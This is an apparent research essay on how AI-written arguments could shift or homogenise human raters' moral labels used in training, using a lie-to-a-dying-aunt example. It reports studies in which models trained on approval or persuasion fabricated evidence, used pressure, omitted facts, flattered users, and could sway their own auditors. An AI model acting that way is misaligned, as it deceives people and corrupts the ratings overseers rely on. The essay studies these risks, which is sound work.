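For some time, the best-known evidence that approval training makes models misleading was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People had a few minutes to check each answer a model gave about a long text, or each program it wrote. After RLHF, they approved more of its work and accepted wrong answers more often, though the work was hardly more often correct. This evidence is now much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

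Newer experiments explicitly reward persuasion, so they show what happens once the incentive is in place. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest one with people. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds on a political issue. The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted shift.

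With open models, choosing among drafts this way raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It made a small model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

People seem to be persuaded by the amount of information. Models that made more checkable claims changed more minds, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Of the eight instructions Hackenburg and colleagues tried, telling models to pack in facts was the most persuasive, but it also made them less accurate. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Models pushed to make many claims seem to run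 out of accurate ones. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because a model told to make information up made more of them but was no more persuasive.

The loss of accuracy may therefore shrink as models learn more facts. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message, and 95.7% of them counted as accurate. The result covers one model at one time, but it suggests that persuasion and accuracy can rise together.

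In a more controlled setting, Wei, Desai and colleagues trained small models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026). Each case had a fixed list of evidence. Another model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. With a sceptical juror starting at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 37 to 86 for another.

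The prosecutors also became less honest. They invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. They also used more pressure, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts, so honest persuasion was possible, but the reward did not distinguish it from dishonest persuasion. The behavior carried over to simulated conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which were not part of the training.

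Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped at the start, but the effect wore off as training continued. Penalising each forbidden tactic worked better and cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but it also limited the gain in persuasiveness, with the juror's shift rising by only about 27%. Wei, Desai and colleagues also trained models to recognise invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

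The juror was a model, so the results may not hold for people. El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain*. Models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users got better at it, and also produced more misleading sales pitches, inflammatory rhetoric and disinformation.

### From juries and voters to moral labels

Nobody has published an experiment that trains a model on how far its arguments move people's moral ratings and then measures whether its arguments become more slanted. The case that this would happen rests on separate findings. Teng and colleagues found that chatbots instructed to shift people's moral ratings did so, at least for a few minutes. In political conversations, a reward model learned which replies change people's opinions. Small models rewarded only for changing a simulated juror's mind became more deceptive.

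A model could more easily learn to choose arguments that change its own labels when the questions are moral. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training a small model on persuasive text increased the attitude change it produced, and that people were easier to move on topics where opinions were less settled. Companies have the most reason to seek reflective labels on those topics. The model's trained slant could also affect labels that people later give without its help. In the political experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

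The effect may be weaker in commercial training, because the political and courtroom experiments rewarded persuasion directly, whereas a company would normally reward several qualities at once. Raters might also mark down an argument that feels pushy. If the model that writes the arguments is frozen, it would get no reward for persuading anyone, so much depends on whether the same ratings train both the replies and the arguments.

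Where training rewards arguments that change labels, the effect will probably be stronger with better models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models changed people's political views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions who had researched the issues in advance. The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The researchers warn that a misaligned AI could use such skill on the people who audit it, and raters have a similar job.

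An opponent might expose misleading arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic arguing against each solution kept the mathematics judge reliable for much longer, although they had to limit the length of the critiques to stop the critic winning by writing more. In tests on code and logic puzzles, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate improved the judging for three of five pairs of models. It helped only where the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check instead of summarising it as testimony. A rater can check what the doctors said about the aunt, but cannot check in the same way whether her fear outweighs her daughter's wish to say goodbye.

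Fact-checking would also miss much of the problem, because an argument can mislead by leaving something out. Wei, Desai and colleagues could count fabrications because every case came with a complete list of evidence, but their list of eleven forbidden tactics doesn't list omission separately. An argument that accurately describes the aunt's fear but never mentions her daughter would contain no false claim. If it won more approval than a fuller account, training on that approval would favour it.

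## Do raters who hear the same AI's arguments end up with the same moral views?

When one model helps all of a company's raters, they get their considerations from the same source, so their labels may become more alike even if the average label doesn't change. This loss of variety, called homogenization, matters because the variety carries information. If half the raters would accept the lie to the dying aunt and half would reject it, a model trained on their labels should learn that people disagree. But if the help has made the ratings more alike, the next model will learn a consensus that the raters would not have reached alone.

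### How a shared suggestion narrows the ratings

Suppose the raters' unassisted ratings of the lie average 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between 30 and 70. Every rater then hears an argument for 70 and moves halfway there. A rater at 30 moves to 50 and a rater at 70 stays at 70, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. Every other gap also halves, so the standard deviation falls to 10, as it would if the argument were for any other rating.

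Suppose instead that half the raters, chosen at random, hear an argument for 30 and the other half hear one for 70. The standard deviation within each half is 10, but the halves now centre on 40 and 60, so the spread of the whole group is about 14. The general formula is

new spread = √((1 − a)² × s² + a² × t²)

where a is the uptake, s is the spread of the raters' own views and t is the spread of the suggestions. A single suggestion has no spread, so t is 0. With suggestions of 30 and 70, t is 20.

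| What raters hear | Average rating | Spread | Pairs of raters within 10 points | Pairs on the same side of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | 28% | 50% |
| 70 | 60 | 10 | 52% | 73% |
| Half hear 30, half hear 70 | 50 | 14 | 37% | 50% |

Varied suggestions reduce the loss of variety in raters' views but don't prevent it. If raters move halfway toward the suggestions they receive, the suggestions would need a spread of about 35 to keep the spread of raters' views at 20, which is much wider than the raters' own views.

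The effect is small at lower uptake: with the 11% estimated earlier from the laptop dilemma of Landes and colleagues, a single suggestion would reduce the spread from 20 to about 18. But small losses could add up if raters carry part of each shift into later rounds. If uptake is one half and raters keep a fifth of each shift, the spread of their own views shrinks by a tenth every round, to about 7 after ten rounds. By then, even ratings collected without AI help would vary little.

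On the 0 to 100 scale, agreement rises in both assisted cases, although nothing in the calculation makes any rating more accurate. A company that judges its labels by how often raters agree would think they had improved. Real annotators also agreed more in the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, where unanimous tags became several times more common once people saw GPT-4's suggestions.

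Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that high agreement among AI reviewers did not mean better judgment. They studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The AI scores also predicted acceptance less well on the 8,015 papers with both kinds of review. Given one accepted and one rejected paper picked at random, the average human score ranks the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71%. Some of this gap may be because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more reviews reduces noise.

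### How wide a range of views do models offer?

Using models from several companies would preserve variety only if the models suggest different things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones would score 1. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. The models mostly compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

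These scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. About 80% of the new metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models mentioned a river. But neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

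*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' moral judgments with people's. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 human verdicts and the reasons people gave. Language models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

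Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the models' values are ordinary, but the models rarely mention the less common considerations that people raise, such as child welfare. The models' verdicts matched people's well when most people agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, and the gap was only slightly smaller for a panel of different models, at about 30 points. The users of one forum don't represent everyone, but a company would want reflective labels most for divisive dilemmas.

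Models also narrow the labels by writing the replies that raters choose between. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models on the same everyday requests. They compared secular with traditional values, and personal autonomy with security. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The models' English replies leaned towards secular values and autonomy, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

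When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. In their example, a person writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but raters who see only secular replies can't record that preference. Similarly, a rater might think the aunt should know she is dying so that she can pray or see a priest. If none of the replies mentions this, the label will miss the rater's main reason.

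Models may still produce the missing views when asked. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. This method taught models varied preferences better than collecting separate replies from 21 models. However, *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) found that, across seven models and 100 questions, instructions to be diverse had a negligible effect compared with more structured methods. So did raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. The results may differ because a model that writes all its replies together can make each one unlike the others.

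### Training on one-sided labels

Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, accounts for much of this narrowness. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage. Two fully trained versions kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. On a set of value-laden conversations, the first version kept only 22%. Most of its loss came when it learned from example answers written by only two other models. Its answers to the value-laden conversations still often contradicted one another, so similar answers don't always take the same side. Contradictions became less common in the second version.

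Reward training can also turn a slight majority into near-unanimity. In the standard theory,

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose the model is equally likely to condone the lie to the aunt or to advise honesty, and 55% of raters prefer the condoning reply. By the formula for reward models given earlier, that reply scores 0.2 points higher. At β = 1, the trained model condones the lie 55% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 10 it does so 88% of the time, and at β = 20, 98%. If all the raters first hear the argument for 70, the share who rate the lie above 50 rises from 50% to 84%. If the same 84% prefer the condoning reply, β = 2 is enough to make the model condone the lie over 96% of the time.

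*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested what happens when training always favours one side, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to put individual choice or the group first. The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly every question, including questions on topics left out of training. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mainly because they could no longer tell which answer matched that side. Training them only to recognise each side's answers restored much of their ability to take the other side.

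Commercial training combines many goals, so its effects may be milder. But a model trained on labels that have converged might also argue badly for the minority view, even if the company asks it for both sides, and the next raters would then hear a weaker case for that view.

### When the AI writes the raters' reasons

Some companies ask raters to explain their labels, and raters may use AI to help write the explanations. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how such help changes the opinions that readers see in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about their political opinions. An AI then wrote its own version from their rating, their bullet points or their paragraph, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred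 it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

Readers who did not know about the AI then rated both versions. With AI help, writers seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8) and more optimistic (9.6). They also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 qualities. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident seemed 18 points more confident with AI help, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. Röttger and colleagues did not measure whether the writers changed their minds, but a company that trained on such explanations would learn only how the opinions looked.

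Writers objected to many of these distortions, including seeming more extreme, yet still preferred the AI's text. Warning them about the distortions changed neither how often they edited the text nor how often they preferred it. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not work either. Using reward models trained on the readers' ratings to pick the draft predicted to distort the writer's position least cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%.

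Writers valued clarity and confidence, but paragraphs that sounded less extreme also sounded less clear and less confident, so a company that trains its AI on approval would tend to undo the correction. The distorted paragraphs were also more persuasive. Where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, its version moved their opinions 2.9 points further than the writer's own did. If raters read one another's AI-assisted explanations, the distortion could spread to people who never used the AI.

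### Do people converge when they deliberate?

Experiments that record opinions before and after a discussion are better evidence of convergence than the narrowing of topics that Qiu and colleagues measured in GPT-4 conversations. They also show that opinions can converge without an AI.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some watched an unrelated video, some reflected alone on written questions, and some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the video, 0.45 after solitary reflection and 0.56 after the chatbot.

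Differences in opinion narrowed about two-thirds as much in the video groups as in the chatbot groups, and about four-fifths as much in the groups that had reflected alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepared people for deeper consensus, but they don't report whether the differences between the three conditions were larger than chance would produce. People's opinions moved about the same total distance in all three.

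The Habermas Machine's groups also converged, but the comparison group had no discussion, so we can't tell what an ordinary conversation would have done. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the machine's statements presented the majority position better than human mediators' statements and included the minority position about equally well. Hearing the majority's case more clearly could itself draw people towards it.

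Private conversations with a chatbot gave a different result. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. It compared the results with earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts. The polls reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 points, while the policy conversations increased it by about 0.1 points on a 0 to 10 scale. That increase was not significantly different from the change among people who discussed travel (p = 0.07), so the safer conclusion is that the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together.

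The spread calculation assumes that everyone hears the same suggestion, but a chatbot can adapt to each person. Hewitt and colleagues suspect such sycophancy, though they did not test for it. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's opinions barely moved during a conversation with a chatbot (0.12 points, not significant), while the chatbot's position moved 1.2 points toward theirs, closing most of the gap. A company that lets raters chat freely might therefore keep more variety in their views than one that shows everyone the same three arguments. But a chatbot that shifts toward each rater's view also gives that rater little to reflect on.

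A model's instructions matter too. In simulations from *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model told to be neutral moved a simulated group's opinions towards the middle. By contrast, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot added variety to online discussions, even when participants knew it was an AI.

### Shared reasons or a shared source?

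Good arguments ought to produce some convergence. If raters disagree because only half of them know that the aunt will probably die within a day, telling the others should bring the ratings together, and the only disagreement lost would be what came from missing information. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two effects of human discussion. Deliberation can move people towards the views they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, but a group's social dynamics may also make its members' views more alike without bringing them any closer to those views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) supports the first possibility, at least for human groups, because it links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments.

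A model might be a fairer source than any one person. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that a language model has no class, race or family of its own and has learned from the writing of people in many social positions, so its judgments might approach a "view from everywhere". But Neuman also warns that a single moderate answer can hide the fact that groups have incompatible values. Suppose one group of raters puts honesty first and rates the lie 20, while another puts comfort first and rates it 80. If the model argues for 50 and everyone moves halfway, the groups end up at 35 and 65. They look closer to agreement, but neither has answered the other's main reason.

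Narrower ratings in a single group can't show which of these processes produced them. A better experiment would give all raters the same facts about the aunt, then randomly assign them to groups. Two groups could hear arguments from different models, others could hear arguments from human writers with different moral outlooks, and another could have the same time to think but hear no arguments. If shared reasons cause the convergence, all the groups that hear arguments should end up near the same average, perhaps 55. If the source causes it, each group should converge near the rating its own source suggested, perhaps 40 in one group and 60 in another. With 100 raters in each group and a spread of 10, each average would be accurate to about 2 points, so a 20-point gap would be easy to detect.

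Another group should see only a suggested rating, without reasons. If its ratings narrow as much as those of the groups that see arguments, the arguments added nothing to the convergence. Krügel and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the trolley dilemma and found that ChatGPT's recommendation had about the same effect with or without an argument. But they measured how far apart opposite recommendations pushed people's judgments, not whether people who saw the same recommendation came to agree more.

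The experiment needs the human writers because two groups that heard from different models might reach the same average either because the models found the same good reasons or because their training left out the same reasons. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences in how six models affected people's opinions, which fits either explanation.

Some results suggest that hearing the same reasons can move people's opinions in the same direction. Hewitt and colleagues also found that conversations with the models tended to move average opinions in the same direction as the deliberative polls, where people had heard from one another and from experts. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, average opinions moved against facial recognition and against work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, by about a third of a point each. They moved the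 same way with and without the chatbot, so the chatbot probably wasn't the cause. But every participant had read the same short briefing, which could have been a shared source of reasons. These were also policy questions, where facts about costs and effects can settle part of a disagreement. Raters who all know the facts about the aunt may still disagree about whether her peace of mind matters more than her right to know.

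## How can harmful drift be told apart from better moral judgment?

A company that asks raters to weigh arguments wants some of their labels to change. If a rater moves from 40 to 55 on the lie to the dying aunt, the model may have helped or misled them. The company would lose the benefit of reflection if it undid every such change, but it would let the model determine the labels if it accepted them all. Harmful drift is a change in the labels over successive rounds that the AI's influence causes and better reasons don't justify. To find it, a company has to judge both what caused the change and whether better reasons support it.

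*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences that change because people learn something from changes in what people value. A rater who learns that the aunt will probably die within a day has a better-informed view than before, so that change is easy to defend. But if the rater already knew all the facts, and the arguments left them caring more about peace of mind and less about candour, their new values are no more informed or rational than the old ones. The rater would choose 40 under the old values and 55 under the new ones, and has no third set of values for deciding between them.

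The researcher Nora Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it happened. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann calls a change illegitimate if something seriously impedes the person's ability to determine it for themselves and correct its course. In one example, a person suspects that there is something valuable in jazz and listens for weeks until they love it. In another, a person joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it too. Both end up with the same taste, so the moral difference must lie in the process. Ammann finds a third case ambiguous, in which a person comes to love jazz because a recommendation algorithm keeps showing them videos.

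A rater who reads a model's arguments every working day probably resembles the third person most. Nobody coerces them, but they didn't set out to rethink their views on lying, and a model selects what they read.

### Raw ratings change too

A difference between the assisted label and the raw rating may not come from the AI's influence, because the rater might have given a different raw rating on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for people who had rated the same or similar items more than once. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to an AI is, 36% did.

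One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user types "Hello" and the AI offers to help. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harm, and rated a request for much the same thing in more technical language 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes of conflicting ratings. The annotator may have no opinion, which is the likely explanation for "Hello", or may construct one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Someone rated a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Most conflicting ratings of value-laden content had this second cause. A question about a dying aunt will probably produce similar variation, since a rater may think first of the aunt's fear on one occasion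 and of how they would feel if their own family lied to them on another.

Ordinary variation can hide the AI's influence on one person. In both datasets, the shifts in an annotator's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a single rater could easily move from 40 to 55 without reading any argument. If 100 raters varied independently by that much, their average would vary by only about 1.5 points, so a 15-point rise in that average would be strong evidence that something had moved them. But averaging doesn't remove influences that affect every rater alike, such as the wording of the question.

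Raw ratings can also be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on whether the request was harmful. Even without AI arguments, the human view therefore depends on whose ratings a company keeps.

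This doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. An annotator can misread "harmful" the same way every time. One who rates every request 100 is also perfectly consistent, so the link between consistency and strictness may partly come from people who rate near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

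A better baseline for the aunt would be several raw ratings from each person, given on different days and to different wordings. If a rater's earlier ratings were 35, 40 and 52, a 55 after reading the arguments is unremarkable. If they were 39, 40 and 41, the arguments probably moved the rater to 55, and the company can then ask whether they did so fairly.

### Would the rater endorse the change after learning how it came about?

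The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how experts often distinguish manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. One way to apply this distinction is to tell the rater everything about the process and ask for their judgment again.

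In the aunt's case, the company could tell the rater that they had first marked 40, and that a model trained on earlier raters' approval had chosen the considerations and left out the daughter abroad. A rater who raised the number because of the doctors' forecast would probably keep the 55, since the forecast is equally good evidence whoever mentions it. A rater who raised it because the model emphasized the aunt's fear might feel misled and lower it.

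A problem with this test is that the person who answers has already changed. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, Bob would also endorse his conversion once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give some evidence that this matters in practice. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that risked leading users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't authentically theirs, or to actions that conflicted with their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average.

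Some users who sent personal messages drafted by an AI later regretted its influence, writing things like "it wasn't me". A rater's endorsement a few weeks after full disclosure is therefore better evidence of improved moral judgment than one given on the same screen as the argument.

The test can also lead raters to reject good changes. People generally trust human moral advisors more than AI ones, so a rater might withdraw a well-founded rating of 55 just because an AI prompted it. And if training has given the model a slant that nobody has noticed, the company can't disclose it, so the rater will endorse or reject an incomplete account of what happened.

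### Does the judgment survive the strongest opposing argument?

According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. A company can test this by giving raters the best case for the other side. After marking 55, the rater might read that the aunt asked a direct question, that she has a daughter she might want to call, and that nobody asked her whether she would prefer comfort to the truth. If the rating falls back to 41, the model's one-sidedness probably caused most of the increase. If it drops only to 53, the reasons for the increase have withstood at least one serious challenge.

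The result depends on who writes the opposing case. Dierking and colleagues found that models trained to favour one side became worse at taking the other, so the model that argued for comfort may argue poorly for honesty. The test would be harder to pass if humans or another company's model wrote the opposing case.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, has warned that AI systems sincerely trying to help could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Developers can easily measure whether an argument changed someone's mind, so they can train models to persuade. Training a model to defend people is much harder, because nobody has a good way to measure the difference between manipulation and useful discussion. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical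 reasoning is and what makes it reliable.

If Dai is right, two very persuasive arguments about the aunt might show only which model writes better. A persuasive but bad argument could also lead someone to abandon a sound judgment, so a rating that fails this test isn't necessarily wrong.

Other researchers have replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly and notice when something is off. Dai accepts that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but expects this to fail against an AI that is much more persuasive than people are. No experiment on moral labels settles this disagreement. In the meantime, a company could ask raters whether they feel uneasy about a conclusion even when they can't find a flaw in it, since a numerical rating alone wouldn't record this.

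### Does the judgment depend on the order or source of the arguments?

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, describes an AI that wants to ask people whether some conduct is manipulative. The AI can foresee that their answer will depend on how it presents the question. Asking them doesn't settle the matter, because the AI has to choose how to ask.

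A company can measure this dependence by randomizing the order. Suppose 200 raters read both the argument about the aunt's fear and the one about her daughter, with half reading each one first. If the two groups' ratings average 54 and 52, the order hardly matters, but if they average 60 and 45, it matters a great deal. Chance alone would rarely produce a 15-point gap between groups this large.

Order sways even professional philosophers, so a strong order effect doesn't prove manipulation. Raw ratings also vary with wording. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the annotators' pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. But a strong order effect does mean that the raters haven't reached a settled view. A company that showed everyone the fear argument first and stored 60 would be recording the effect of its chosen order as the raters' considered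 judgment.

Changing only the name attached to an argument is a weak test of its source's influence. In the experiments by Krügel and by Landes, people responded about equally to moral advice from a named AI and from a named human, so most arguments would pass this test. Comparing arguments from different models and from human writers, as described earlier, is a stronger test because it changes who selects the considerations.

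### Could the rater have rejected the argument?

Ammann's criterion depends partly on people's working conditions. Raters have little power to correct the course of a change if they can't ask what the model left out, or if they lose pay by disagreeing. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI can influence people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and the ability to contest the result. For a rater, reversibility could mean being able to review the aunt's case a month later, with the arguments for both sides, and replace the 55.

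Raters also need to be able to reject bad arguments, and a company can test this directly. CriticGPT's contractors inserted bugs into code, and a company could similarly insert a flaw into an argument. For example, the flawed argument might be that the lie can't wrong the aunt because she will never discover it. That reasoning would excuse any undiscovered lie, so raters can reject it even if they approve of this one.

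Suppose new raters notice the flaw 60% of the time. If raters who have worked with the model for three months notice it only 35% of the time, the company has a problem, even if none of their labels looks wrong. If they notice it 75% of the time, practice with arguments has probably made them better judges. This is one of the few checks where the company knows the right answer, because it put the flaw there.

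A rater can keep the skill and not use it. Sharma and colleagues stress that a person can keep all their abilities and still make a judgment that isn't authentically theirs. At the end of a shift, a tired rater who would normally ask about the daughter may accept the 55.

Ammann also warns that a system that influences the people it predicts can become more accurate by making them easier to predict. An AI assistant, for instance, might narrow someone's tastes until they always want a burger and fries. A reward model could likewise get better at predicting moral labels because the raters' answers had become simpler, without learning anything about morality, and a company could mistake this for success. A commenter on Ammann's essay objects that influence doesn't always make people more predictable, since clickbait can win the next click while making a person less predictable later. Rising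 accuracy is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself show harm.

### What would make the new judgment better?

Even a change that passes all of these tests may not be an improvement. Whether it is one depends on what moral judgments are, which is a question for metaethics. Suppose some raters come from families in which relatives decide who is told what. They first give the lie a 65. The model argues that people have a right to know about their own deaths, and the raters lower their score to 45. They were free to reject the model's argument, and they keep the 45 after full disclosure, after hearing the opposing case, and whichever argument they read first.

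A moral realist thinks some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes, and asks whether 45 is closer to the truth than 65. The tests help answer that only if careful judgment tends to track moral truth, and nobody has an independent way to check that it does. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog says the biggest part of the challenge of getting AI to do good philosophy is that the answers are generally unverifiable. Carlsmith likewise notes that forecasters can eventually learn whether they were right, while people making moral judgments get no such feedback, and a growing consensus may still be wrong. For a realist, manipulation might also move a rater closer to the truth, since somebody whom a cult bullied into opposing slavery would still be right about it.

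A constructivist holds that the correct moral judgments are the ones that a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce. If the tests describe a sound procedure, the raters' 45 is the better label, because there is no further moral truth that it could fail to match. The disagreement is then about whether the procedure is sound. Probably no constructivist would accept 15 minutes of paid reading, with considerations that one company's model selected, as a sound procedure.

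A relativist asks whether the change fits the standards of the person or group. Perhaps these families keep bad news from the dying to spare them distress, and the raters learned from the model that this aunt finds uncertainty more distressing than bad news. The 45 would then correct a mistake by the families' own standards. But if the raters changed their ratings because the model introduced an ideal of individual autonomy that the families don't share, it replaced the families' standards, even if the change passes the tests. This could happen often, because models mentioned autonomy far more than people did in the comparison by Russo and colleagues. The relativist's verdict also depends on whether the rater's or the family's standards apply, because a rater may sincerely adopt an ideal that their relatives reject.

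A company can collect labels without first settling metaethics. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to aligning AI, which gives rival moral views a say in decisions, usually in proportion to how plausible they seem. A company could adapt this by training more confidently on changes that all three readings support, such as a rater's response to the doctors' forecast, than on those that only one supports.

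Dale and Saad focus on a much harder case, evolutionary debunking arguments. These hold that people should doubt their moral beliefs because evolution shaped those beliefs to aid survival and reproduction, not to be true. If a model convinced raters of such an argument, it could change their answers to nearly every moral question at once. Even if the raters endorsed the change, defended it against opponents and reached it regardless of the order in which they heard the arguments, the company still wouldn't know whether their judgment had improved or they had made an enormous mistake.

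Carlsmith proposes that AI should do philosophy in the way people would endorse on reflection. He doesn't assume that this way is objectively correct. For example, there may be no single right way to extend existing moral practice to using pigs in medical experiments, but people may still care that AI extends it their way. He expects advanced AI to know how people would reason and thinks the harder problem is getting it to reason that way. He accepts that different people might endorse different conclusions, even on reflection.

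In a reply to the essay, Dai argues that human evaluations don't look safe against superhuman optimisation. Dai adds that people disagree so much that many of their ways of doing philosophy must be wrong, so AI developers would have to either impose one tradition on everybody or reproduce the whole mixture, errors included. The dispute is about whether human endorsement on reflection defines the right answer or is only fallible evidence of it. In the aunt example, Carlsmith's standard would favour a rating of 55 that raters would still endorse after careful reflection. Dai worries that nobody could tell such a rating from one that a sufficiently persuasive model had produced.

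### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

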